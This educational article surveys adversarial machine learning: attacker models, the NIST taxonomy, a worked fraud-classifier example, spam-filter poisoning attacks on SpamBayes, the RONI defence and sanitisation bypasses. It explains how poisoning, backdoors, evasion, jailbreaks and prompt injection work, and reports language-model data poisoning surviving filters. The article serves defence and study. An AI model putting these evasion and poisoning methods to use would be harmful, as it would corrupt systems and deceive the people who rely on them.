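# Modelling attackers and choosing defences for machine learning systems

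## How an attacker on a learned system is described

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, chatbots and software assistants built on language models. Each contains a learned component, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it by hand. An attacker can reach that component through the data that shaped it, the inputs it receives, the answers it returns, or the stored numbers that make it up. Ordinary software does not offer these routes. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field's first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could get it past a filter.

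No defence works against every conceivable attacker, so security engineers begin by describing the one they want to defend against. This description, called an attacker model (also commonly a "threat model" or "adversary model"), covers what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A claim that a system is secure is meaningful only relative to an attacker model.

### Training, inference and errors

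Suppose a bank wants to block card payments made by thieves. Its engineers collect a few million past payments. Each has a list of numbers called features (the amount, the age of the account, whether the device is new) and a label recording whether the payment turned out to be honest or fraudulent. In training, an algorithm goes through these records and adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs, with the parameters fixed. *SoK*, a survey of the field's early years by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), writes the model as a function h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ the parameters set in training.

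A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The bank's classifier gives each payment a score and blocks the payment if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is an honest payment that it blocks, and a false negative is a fraudulent payment that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a model and observe the outputs. Every cardholder has a limited form of it, since a shop's terminal shows whether a payment went through. Cloud services often give customers more information by returning a probability for every class.

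### Why ordinary testing fails under attack

Engineers usually test a classifier on labelled records held out of training. The error rate on those records is a fair estimate of the error rate in use if future inputs come from the same distribution, which Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption by studying the classifier and then sending inputs of a kind that the old records hardly contain. If the engineers also retrain the classifier on recent inputs, the attacker can shift the training data as well. Reshuffling the old records into new training and test sets does not help, because those records do not contain the attack.

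Even where the assumption holds, the usual guarantee covers only average performance. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can be badly wrong in regions where data are rare and still score well, and that an attacker may seek out those regions. Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The classifier blocks 900 of the frauds and mistakenly blocks 990 honest payments, for an accuracy of 98.9 per cent. Thieves then find an unusual kind of payment that the classifier lets through, and they rework 700 of the 900 blocked frauds to match it. False negatives rise from 100 to 800, but accuracy falls only to 98.2 per cent.

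The bank could wait for such losses, collect the new frauds and retrain. Biggio and colleagues call this the reactive arms race, and they recommend that designers instead simulate likely attacks before deployment. In the same paper, they turn that advice into a procedure for testing classifiers, which first requires designers to describe the attacker precisely enough to simulate it.

### The four parts of the attacker model

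Biggio and colleagues propose a four-part description of an attacker, which assumes that the attacker acts rationally. Their description draws on earlier work, including a taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues that sorts attacks along three axes.

The attacker's goal is a quantity the attacker tries to maximise. It depends on which property of the system the attacker wants to violate, and on whether the target is a few particular cases or any case. A spammer who cares only about volume wants to maximise the share of spam that gets through. Someone who wants to recover one user's fingerprint template from a biometric system has a narrower goal, and also wants to use as few queries as possible.

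An attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of each of five things: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the classifier's feedback on queries.

Capability is the attacker's control over data. A designer has to state whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs at the time of use, how many samples of each class the attacker can change, which features, and by how much. The application also sets limits. A malware author may rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage, and features that depend on one another cannot change separately. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and Li that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if the attacker controls more than a share ε/(1+ε) of the training records. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is about 9 per cent of the records.

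The strategy, the fourth part, follows from the other three. Biggio and Roli give it as a single formula. Let S be the samples the attacker starts with, Φ(S) the set of all altered versions that the attacker's capability allows, θ the attacker's knowledge (here no longer just the parameters), and A the objective. Then

best attack = arg max A(S′, θ), taken over every S′ in Φ(S).

The attacker picks the available manipulation that scores highest on the objective, judged by what the attacker knows.

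The bank's classifier shows how the parts interact. Suppose its score is 0.4 for every hundred dollars of the payment, plus 2 if the device is new, plus 1.5 if the merchant is abroad, minus 0.5 for every year the account has existed. The bank rejects payments that score above 3. A thief with a stolen card on a two-year-old account tries to spend $600 abroad from a new device and scores 4.9. The thief can change the amount and the merchant but not the age of the account, and wants the largest single payment that will pass. The limit is $125 abroad and $500 at home, so the formula's solution is a $500 purchase from a domestic shop. If the thief then buys software that imitates the owner's phone, Φ grows while the classifier stays the same. The 2 points for a new device disappear, and the best payment doubles to $1,000.

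Real attackers seldom solve such problems exactly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 in which someone had manipulated the page to evade it. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The formula therefore describes how bad things could get against a competent opponent, not what the next attacker will do.

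### How much the attacker knows

Researchers use three labels for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a black-box attacker knows only the answers it returns, and grey-box covers everything in between. Authors draw these boundaries differently. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also count an attacker who has the parameters but lacks the data. In an older survey, Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box even if the attacker has only partial information about the model or its training data. Because usage varies, the list of five items is a safer way to describe the attacker's knowledge than any of the labels.

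Black-box attackers also know more than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks an animal-recognition system knows that its designers trained it on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. The attacker can gather similar pictures, label them by querying the system, and use them to train a surrogate model. Attacks prepared on the surrogate often work on the original too. Attackers can also do without a surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A user of a cheap image-recognition service can make that many in a few minutes, but it is far too many for a thief who risks losing a stolen card with each refusal.

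Companies compress models and ship them inside phone applications, and Papernot and colleagues note that attackers may recover the parameters by reverse engineering. Former staff and suppliers may also know details of the system. For such reasons, Biggio and colleagues reject security by obscurity, which relies on keeping details hidden, and ask designers to make only minimal and realistic assumptions about what will stay secret. Computer security has long worked this way, but machine learning researchers had to coin a term, "adaptive attack", for an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.

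White-box tests can be criticised as too harsh, since few real attackers know everything about the system. Vassilev and colleagues concede that assuming full knowledge is very strong, but defend it as a way to measure the worst case. Biggio and Roli likewise treat the result as an upper bound on the damage. The result is an upper bound only if the simulated attack uses its knowledge well, because a clumsy attack with full knowledge can still do less harm than a skilful one without it. Secrecy keeps some value on this view because it makes the attacker spend more time and queries, and a designer can benefit from the delay without relying on it.

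### The NIST vocabulary

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2025 to give the field a common language. The report separately covers predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to an input, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It does not cover conventional break-ins, which existing computer security taxonomies already describe, and it refers readers to MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base for a catalogue of cases.

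For predictive systems, the report distinguishes two life-cycle stages, training and deployment, and three attacker goals. An availability breakdown denies others timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. The attacker pursues these goals with some combination of six capabilities, though one of these is a restriction.

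| Capability | What it means | Attacks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying training records | Poisoning, which makes the resulting model misbehave |
| Model control | Changing the parameters, or sending corrupt updates where several parties train a model together | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Altering the inputs of a deployed model | Evasion, which makes a trained model mishandle an input |
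| Label limit | The attacker can add records but cannot choose their labels | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | Changing the training code or a library it uses | Some backdoors |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and receiving predictions | Black-box evasion; extraction, which recovers a model or its data from answers |

A backdoor is planted misbehaviour that a model shows only when an input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker usually needs two of these capabilities: control of training data to plant the backdoor, and control of an input to set it off.

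Attackers of generative systems can have any of the same three goals or a fourth, misuse, which means getting round the safeguards that developers build into their models to prevent harmful uses. Unlike in the bank's case, this attacker is often a paying customer who is entitled to use the system. An input that gets round the safeguards is usually called a jailbreak. "Prompt injection" commonly refers to a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and a language model that reads the material follows them against its user's wishes. The NIST index uses "prompt injection" for attacks in the prompt itself, including jailbreaks, and "indirect prompt injection" for the hidden kind, so readers have to check which meaning a source uses.

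### One classifier, three attackers

Designers can defend against attacks in four ways. They can restrict access to the data, the parameters or the query interface; harden the model so that the same manipulation achieves less; detect attacks in the training data or in use; and limit the harm that a successful attack does. This grouping is for convenience and does not come from any of the taxonomies above. Vassilev and colleagues stress that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs on which much of cryptography rests, and that most defences are empirical and may fail when attackers improve. A bank that uses only one kind of defence therefore has no other protection if that defence fails.

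Which kind of defence comes first depends on the attacker. The thief in the earlier example is an outside customer who seeks an integrity violation, has black-box knowledge, and controls the amount, the merchant and perhaps the device. The bank cannot shut customers out, since taking payments is its business. It can freeze a card after several refusals, which makes probing harder, but a $500 purchase from a domestic shop might succeed at the first attempt. It is better to harden the classifier with features that a thief cannot easily set. If the engineers add 1.5 points for a purchase unlike anything in the owner's history, the largest such purchase the thief can make from a new device falls from $500 to $125. The bank will also refuse some honest customers who buy something unusual on a new phone.

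None of this stops an attacker who supplies training data. A firm might sell the bank labelled fraud records from elsewhere for the monthly retraining, and its owner might want every future payment to one shop to pass. The supplier knows the features, because it has to deliver records in that format, but not the parameters. It can add or relabel records up to its share of the data. By labelling fraudulent payments to the shop as honest, it can make the classifier learn a large negative weight for the shop, which would outweigh the points for unusual purchases. Freezing cards after refusals doesn't help, because these payments aren't refused. The bank needs to detect the attack instead, which it can do by comparing the supplier's labels with complaints from its own customers and examining any shop whose weight changes sharply after retraining. A check of overall accuracy would probably miss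 the backdoor, since few payments in the bank's own test records go to that shop.

An insider defeats both defences. An engineer who maintains the classifier can read the parameters, knows which checks the bank runs on its suppliers, and may be able to edit the threshold. The bank can start by restricting access, requiring a second person to approve every change to the model and logging who copies its parameters. But whoever maintains the system will still know how it works. The bank can limit the resulting losses with a rule outside the model, for instance that any account sending more than $1,000 a day to new recipients needs confirmation by telephone. The rule applies whatever score the classifier computes, as long as the engineer cannot edit the rule too. It also limits losses from the thief and the supplier, but it does not prevent many small thefts.

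### Attackers who work together

Taken separately, these three descriptions miss the case where the supplier and the thief work together. A backdoor attack requires both access to the training data and the ability to make payments. Neither attacker has both alone, but the supplier can provide the first and the thief the second.

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, study such collusion, which they define as explicit coordination where one attack improves another. They describe an attacker with seven sets of properties: objective, role, capability, optimisation, knowledge of the model, interaction with the model, and knowledge of the data. Role, the main addition to the older scheme, places the attacker in the chain of people who build and run a system, from data owners and code providers to the service provider and its clients. They also redefine some familiar terms. "Capability" covers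 only whether the attacker departs from the procedure that the role prescribes or merely observes. They assume by default that every attacker knows the defences, so they use "adaptive" for an attacker who adjusts each query to earlier answers. They add that describing attackers as tuples allows an operation that combines two attacker models into one.

Attackers might cooperate simply to save money. An attacker searching for an input that fools a model sends many queries and normally discards the failures, but a second attacker could use the model's answers to train a copy of it. The two could share the cost of the queries, or one could sell the answers to the other. Duddu and colleagues use analogies to support the likelihood of such a trade, including criminal markets where one party steals data and another exploits it. Their experiments address how much an attacker would gain, not how likely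 the trade is.

Combining two attacks can make one of them much more effective. In one test, an attacker tried to tell whether a particular group made up 45 or 55 per cent of the training data of a model for celebrity photographs. Using independently trained stand-in models, the attacker was right 70 per cent of the time on average (guessing would give 50), with wide variation between runs. Using stand-ins that a partner had copied from the target by querying it, the attacker was right 98 or 99 per cent of the time. Other pairs of attacks interfere with each other. After one attacker had poisoned an image classifier, even with the largest number of queries the researchers allowed, a second attacker's copy of it agreed with the original on about 40 per cent of test images, compared with 67 per cent for an unpoisoned model.

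Duddu and colleagues also find that an attacker who already has certain knowledge doesn't need a partner to supply it. A designer who plans for a white-box attacker has therefore accounted for many alliances without having to list them. Alliances that pool capabilities need to be considered separately, because a thief who knew every parameter of the bank's classifier would still need the supplier to change its training data.

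## A spam filter that learns from its own mail

Planting a backdoor in the bank's classifier took two attackers, one to change the training data and one to make payments. A spammer can work alone if the spam filter retrains on the mail it receives, because anyone who can send an email can add to the training data. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out what an attacker could do with this access and how a defender might respond. They built on a study of spammers who disguised their messages but did not tamper with the training data.

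### A game with costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a defender and a spammer. The defender gains from every correct classification and loses from every error, and loses far more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through. Measuring a feature may also have a cost for the defender, though in spam filtering it is close to zero. The spammer earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through, minus the cost of the changes that disguise it.

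The defender starts with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence. Each word has a score, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail (the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies). The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total down to the threshold. Suppose that adding a word costs 1, a delivered message earns 20, and the most effective words each lower the total by 1.5. A message that is 10 above the threshold needs seven added words, which leaves a profit of 13. A message that is 40 above needs 27, which would cost more than the message earns, so the spammer doesn't disguise it.

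The defender then adapts to this strategy. Ordinary naive Bayes uses the probability that a spammer would write the message x′ that has arrived. The adapted filter uses the probability that a spammer would write any message x and send it as x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

Many disguised messages have a few innocent words added and score just below the old threshold, so a message like that now looks suspicious.

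Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, ordinary naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the adapted filter missed 164 and ordinary naive Bayes missed 408.

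These results depend on the strong assumptions that each player knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the filter's parameters, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. The following year, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) add that the adapted filter works best against a spammer who plays optimally. If the spammer changes nothing, the adapted filter misclassifies some messages that the ordinary filter would have classified correctly.

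The advantage of moving last is also temporary. Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep adapting to each other, and when spammers could add words to their messages, the game never settled. The added words became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words then began to look legitimate again, and the spammers went back to using them. The defender's average payoff alternated between two values.

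### Three axes and the order of moves

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley wanted a scheme that also covered tampering with training. They proposed one with three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and refined it in the 2010 article.

The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished model's errors without changing its training. The second, security violation, separates attacks on integrity, which here means getting harmful inputs accepted, from attacks on availability, which usually means getting harmless inputs rejected. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. Combining the ends of the three axes gives eight classes of attack. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) later added privacy as another type of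 violation, in an article that shares its title with the NIST report.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the scheme with attacks on a spam filter, each of which can be targeted or indiscriminate.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages that contain the words of a planned spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam that contains ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block them |
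| Exploratory | Disguise a spam message, for instance with synonyms | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

One example of a causative integrity attack rearranges the words of the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words can't tell the two apart. If it learns from the harmless version first, it is more likely to let the pitch through later.

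The axes also determine the rules of a game. The defender moves first by choosing a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the messages that the trained filter will face and, in a causative attack, another procedure for tampering with the training data. The algorithm turns the training data into a filter f, the attacker's procedure produces new messages (using whatever the attacker knows about f), and the players add up the result:

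total cost to the defender = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over new messages x with true labels y.

The influence axis therefore determines which moves the attacker can make, and the other two axes determine the cost function C. In an integrity attack, C is high for spam that gets through, and in an availability attack, it is high for legitimate mail that the filter blocks. C is high for only a few messages in a targeted attack and for many in an indiscriminate one. If a contractor wants the filter to block one rival bid, C is close to zero for every message except that bid.

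Unlike in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker here moves after the defender and may know the finished filter. The attacker also faces no penalty for each change, because Barreno and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree. Limits on the attacker therefore have to come from the description of capability, for instance as a maximum share of the training data that the attacker can control.

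### How SpamBayes scores a message

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, applied the scheme to SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In its scenario, an organisation retrains SpamBayes every week or so on all its users' mail.

SpamBayes splits the header and body of each message into tokens, which are mostly words. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score of the word is

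P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)).

If the training data contain equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, this is just the share of the messages containing w that are spam. A word that has appeared only once or twice would get an extreme score on little evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the score towards a prior guess x:

f(w) = (s x + N(w) P(w)) / (s + N(w)),

where N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets the weight of the guess.

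To score a new message, SpamBayes uses up to 150 of its words, choosing those whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent significance tests, into two numbers, H and S. H is near 1 if the words' scores are generally high, and S is near 1 if they are generally low. The message score is (1 + H − S)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message "ham" (legitimate) if its score is at most 0.15, "spam" if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues count an unsure label on a legitimate message as nearly as bad as a spam label, because the user then has to look through the unsure messages by hand.

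An outsider can shift the scores of rare words much more easily than those of common ones. In an inbox of 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, with x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that appears in two legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0.17. If ten new spam messages contain the word, its score rises to 0.81. Ten new spam messages containing a word that already appears in 200 legitimate and 20 spam messages raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.13. Huang and colleagues point out that attackers therefore face a trade-off, because the rare words whose scores are easiest to shift are also the least likely to appear in later mail.

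### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues consider two causative availability attacks. In the dictionary attack, the attacker wants the filter to reject so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off and sees the attacker's advertisements. In the focused attack, the attacker wants it to reject one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

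The attacker knows how SpamBayes works and can write anything in the body of an email, but can't control the headers. Every message the attacker sends enters the training data labelled "spam". This is the label limit from the NIST list, and it is realistic because the messages really are spam. Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker who could also get messages labelled as legitimate could mount stronger attacks. They don't consider that a user might look through the training data and remove the attack messages.

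The two attacks differ in what the attacker knows about future mail. Nelson and colleagues represent this knowledge as a list **p** of probabilities, one for each word, that the word will appear in the next legitimate message **m**. The attacker chooses the attack message **a** that maximises the expected score of **m** after training:

max over **a** of E[I_**a**(**m**)], with **m** drawn from **p**.

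Adding a word to the attack never hurts the attacker, because it doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the mail should include every possible word, which is impractical but can be approximated with a dictionary. An attacker who knows the exact target message needs only the words in it.

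The researchers ran their experiments on the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) 2005 corpus of 92,189 emails, about 57 per cent of them spam. They simulated the optimal dictionary attack and two practical versions. One used the Aspell spelling dictionary, with 98,568 words, and the other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails from the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

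Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with attack emails making up 1 per cent. Without an attack, SpamBayes correctly classified 97 per cent of legitimate mail. The figure fell to 66 per cent with the Aspell dictionary, 47 per cent with the Usenet list and 4.6 per cent with the optimal attack. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The share of spam caught rose from 80 per cent to between 98 and 100 per cent, so a defender who watched only that figure would have thought the filter was improving.

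However, attack emails that make up one per cent of the messages can contain far more than one per cent of the text. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack emails made up 2 per cent of a 10,000-message inbox, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail. A limit on message length would probably catch attacks this crude.

The focused attack is much less conspicuous. In one test, 300 attack emails sent to an inbox of 5,000 messages changed the classification of 60 per cent of the targets when the attacker could guess 30 per cent of the words in the target. The guesses don't have to be very good because the scores of the included words rise a lot, while the scores of the omitted words fall only slightly.

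### Rejecting messages that do harm

The attacks work because training on certain messages makes the filter worse, and a defender can test for that directly. The Berkeley researchers called their test Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It assumes the defender already has a training inbox and wants to decide which new messages to add.

In the 2010 version, the defender has an inbox of about 1,000 messages and sets aside 50 of them, half spam and half legitimate, for calibration. From the rest, the defender randomly draws three pairs of sets, each with a training set of 100 messages and a separate quiz set of 100 messages with known labels. To test a new message, the defender trains two filters for each pair, one on the training set alone and one on the training set plus the new message, and runs both on the quiz set. The defender then records how many fewer spam and legitimate messages the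 second filter classifies correctly, and averages these changes over the three pairs.

Some change is normal, so the defender runs the same test on the 50 calibration messages and computes the median and standard deviation of their effects. RONI rejects a new message if its effect on either spam or legitimate mail is more than three standard deviations worse than the median. The organisation's deployed filter then trains only on messages that passed.

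RONI rejected every dictionary attack message that Barreno and colleagues tried. The messages' effects were more than five standard deviations from the median, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. With them removed, SpamBayes again classified 95 per cent of legitimate mail correctly, whichever word list the attacker had used.

Nelson and colleagues had also tried changing the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so they reasoned that new thresholds might still separate them. The new thresholds kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but SpamBayes then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1 per cent of the inbox.

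RONI was far less effective against focused attacks. Barreno and colleagues ran 35 of them for each level of attacker knowledge. Attack emails again made up 1 per cent of an inbox of about 1,000.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target classified correctly, no defence | Target classified correctly, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
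| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI measures harm to messages in the quiz sets, but the attacker wants to harm a message that hasn't arrived yet. A dictionary attack raises the scores of words that appear in all kinds of mail, so any random quiz set will show the damage, but a focused attack raises only the scores of words in the target, and the quiz set may contain nothing like it. The rare word from the earlier calculation appears in two of 500 legitimate messages, so a quiz set with 50 of those messages has only about a one in five chance of containing it. Even when the attacker guessed every word in the target, which made overlap with other mail more likely, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

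Larger quiz sets would help somewhat, but a defender might do better by guessing the attacker's goal. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested checking a retrained system on a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them and similar random examples. Similarly, a company worried about losing bids could add mock bids to its quiz set, though this would work only for targets it thought of in advance.

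RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It wrongly rejected 2.8 per cent of legitimate messages and 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam from the training data. The share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 97 to 95 per cent, mostly because more of it was labelled "unsure". The share of spam caught rose from 80 to 87 per cent, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long in the researchers' unoptimised version. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look unlike earlier spam, which would slow the filter's adaptation. Barreno and colleagues leave open whether the defence's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

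People who train their filters by hand may already do something similar. When a contributor to the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adopting RONI, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he already did this by intuition on the few occasions when he trained manually. A person would notice an email containing 90,000 unrelated words, but when an organisation retrains on everyone's mail, nobody checks the emails first.

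### Attackers who know the filter

The dictionary attacks were a weak test of RONI because they were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the rejection rule could spread the dictionary over many emails, so that each email did too little damage to cross the threshold. But each word would then appear in fewer emails, so its score would rise less. Barreno and colleagues did not measure how much harm such an attack could still do.

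Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, ran this kind of test on five other filters for training data. All five remove examples that look unusual, instead of measuring how much harm each example does. One filter discards examples that are far from the average of their class. The other four discard, respectively, examples that are far from that average along the line joining the two class averages, examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly, examples that lie outside the main directions in which the data vary, and examples that are far from their nearest neighbours. The attacker knows the filter, the clean training data and even the test set, and can add poisoned examples equal in number to 3 per cent of the clean data.

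One of their methods places poisoned examples close together. A filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour will accept half a dozen identical examples, however far they are from everything else, because each has five neighbours at distance zero. Filters that measure the distance to a class's average are harder to fool this way because a few points barely move that average. Against these filters, the attacker chooses poisoned examples that maximise test error while all passing the filter. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Koh and colleagues developed approximations. One approximation first picks "decoy" parameters that fit the training data well but do badly on the test set, then looks for poisoned examples that make training produce those parameters.

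On a spam dataset built from Enron's email, the attacks raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent with the filters in place. On film reviews, which the model had to sort into positive and negative, it rose from 12 to 29 per cent. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so a defender who had tested only those would have thought the filters were secure. Koh and colleagues also found that more regularisation, which penalises complicated models, can make a model easier to poison, because the model has less freedom to fit the few poisoned examples without changing elsewhere. This counts against a 2006 proposal by Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley to use regularisation as a defence against every class of causative attack.

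Koh and colleagues give the attacker more knowledge than a real one would usually have, but an attacker may not need to know the filter. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies attacks on models that predict a number instead of a class. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and tries to do damage while keeping the risk of detection low. The attack got past several defences that work in different ways. *TraceGuard* (2026) notes that once any filter relies on some feature of poisoned data, an attacker can add a constraint that suppresses the feature and keeps the harmful effect.

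Defenders can also use what they know. *SAGE* (2026) groups filters by what they assume the defender has at the start, and many need a set of examples that someone has verified as clean. RONI has a similar requirement, because an attacker who poisoned the first inbox would also have poisoned the quiz sets. Some filters need only 100 clean examples. De-Pois uses a fifth of the training data by default, and its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards half a per cent. Filters that need neither clean examples nor trustworthy labels tend to discard a lot of good data. In one comparison of five of their selection criteria on a standard image dataset, several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

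*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports tests of filters for language model training data and concludes that poisoning can survive them, even when the defender knows both the method of the attack and its target.

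## Malware and spam detectors tested before deployment

Biggio and colleagues built a testing procedure around their four-part attacker model. It lets a designer compare classifiers under simulated attack, and they tried it on a spam filter, a biometric lock and a network monitor.

### From an attacker model to a performance curve

After describing the attacker, the designer works out whether the attack would change the proportion of malicious samples, what share of each class the attacker would manipulate, and what the manipulated samples would look like. The designer does this once for the training data and once for the test data.

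Let Y be the true class of a sample, X its features, and A a yes-or-no variable that records whether the attacker has manipulated it. Each class is then a mixture of two groups:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = yes) p(A = yes | Y) + p(X | Y, A = no) p(A = no | Y).

When thieves reworked 700 of the bank's 1,000 frauds, for example, p(A = yes | fraud) was 0.7 and p(A = yes | honest) was 0. Biggio and colleagues assume that untouched samples still follow the old distribution. Designers seldom have a formula for the distribution of manipulated samples, so they can use any method that generates realistic ones.

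The designer then builds new training and test sets by repeatedly drawing a class, a value of A, and a sample from the matching group, and trains and tests the classifier on them as usual. Repeating the test with increasingly strong attacks gives a curve of performance against attack strength, which might be the number of words a spammer can change. The curve starts at the ordinary test result, where the attack strength is zero. Two classifiers with the same ordinary result can lose performance at very different rates as the attacks get stronger.

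### Three systems under simulated attack

In the first application, a designer has to choose among eight spam filters. All are linear classifiers, which add up word weights as naive Bayes does. Four are support vector machines (SVMs) and four use logistic regression, another way of setting the weights. Each type has versions that use 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

The simulated spammer knows all the weights and can change a limited number of words in each message. The best strategy is to start with the words that have the largest weights, adding those the filter treats as innocent and disguising those it treats as suspicious. Biggio and colleagues trained the filters on 10,000 emails from the TREC 2007 collection and tested them on the next 10,000. They measured how much spam each filter caught at false positive rates between 0 and 10 per cent.

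Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. Below that limit, logistic regression with 20,000 words beat the other seven at every attack strength.

The second application is a lock that checks both a fingerprint and a face. Each check produces a matching score, and the system compares how likely the two scores are for the genuine user and for an impostor. Many designers believed that an impostor would have to fake both traits to get in. To test this, Biggio and colleagues used scores from 517 people and assumed that the impostor could copy one trait perfectly. They replaced the impostor's score for that trait with the genuine user's, so they didn't need to build any fakes.

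Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that the system, which checks a face and a fingerprint, accepted 90 per cent of genuine attempts and 0.1 per cent of impostors. A perfect fake face raised the share of impostors accepted to about 10 per cent, and a perfect fake fingerprint raised it to about 70 per cent. The system multiplies the evidence from the two traits, so one very good match can outweigh a poor one. If the fingerprint is 10,000 times more likely to come from the genuine user, and the face is 50 times more likely to come from an impostor, the combined evidence still favours the genuine user by 200 to 1. The researchers concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

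In the third application, a network monitor, the classifier that did best without an attack was the wrong choice. The monitor learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. It describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The monitor retrains on recent traffic, so an attacker can send packets that will enter the training data. The attacker takes packets from a planned intrusion and shuffles their bytes. The shuffled packets do no harm, but they have the same byte frequencies as the real ones, so the monitor learns to treat those frequencies as normal.

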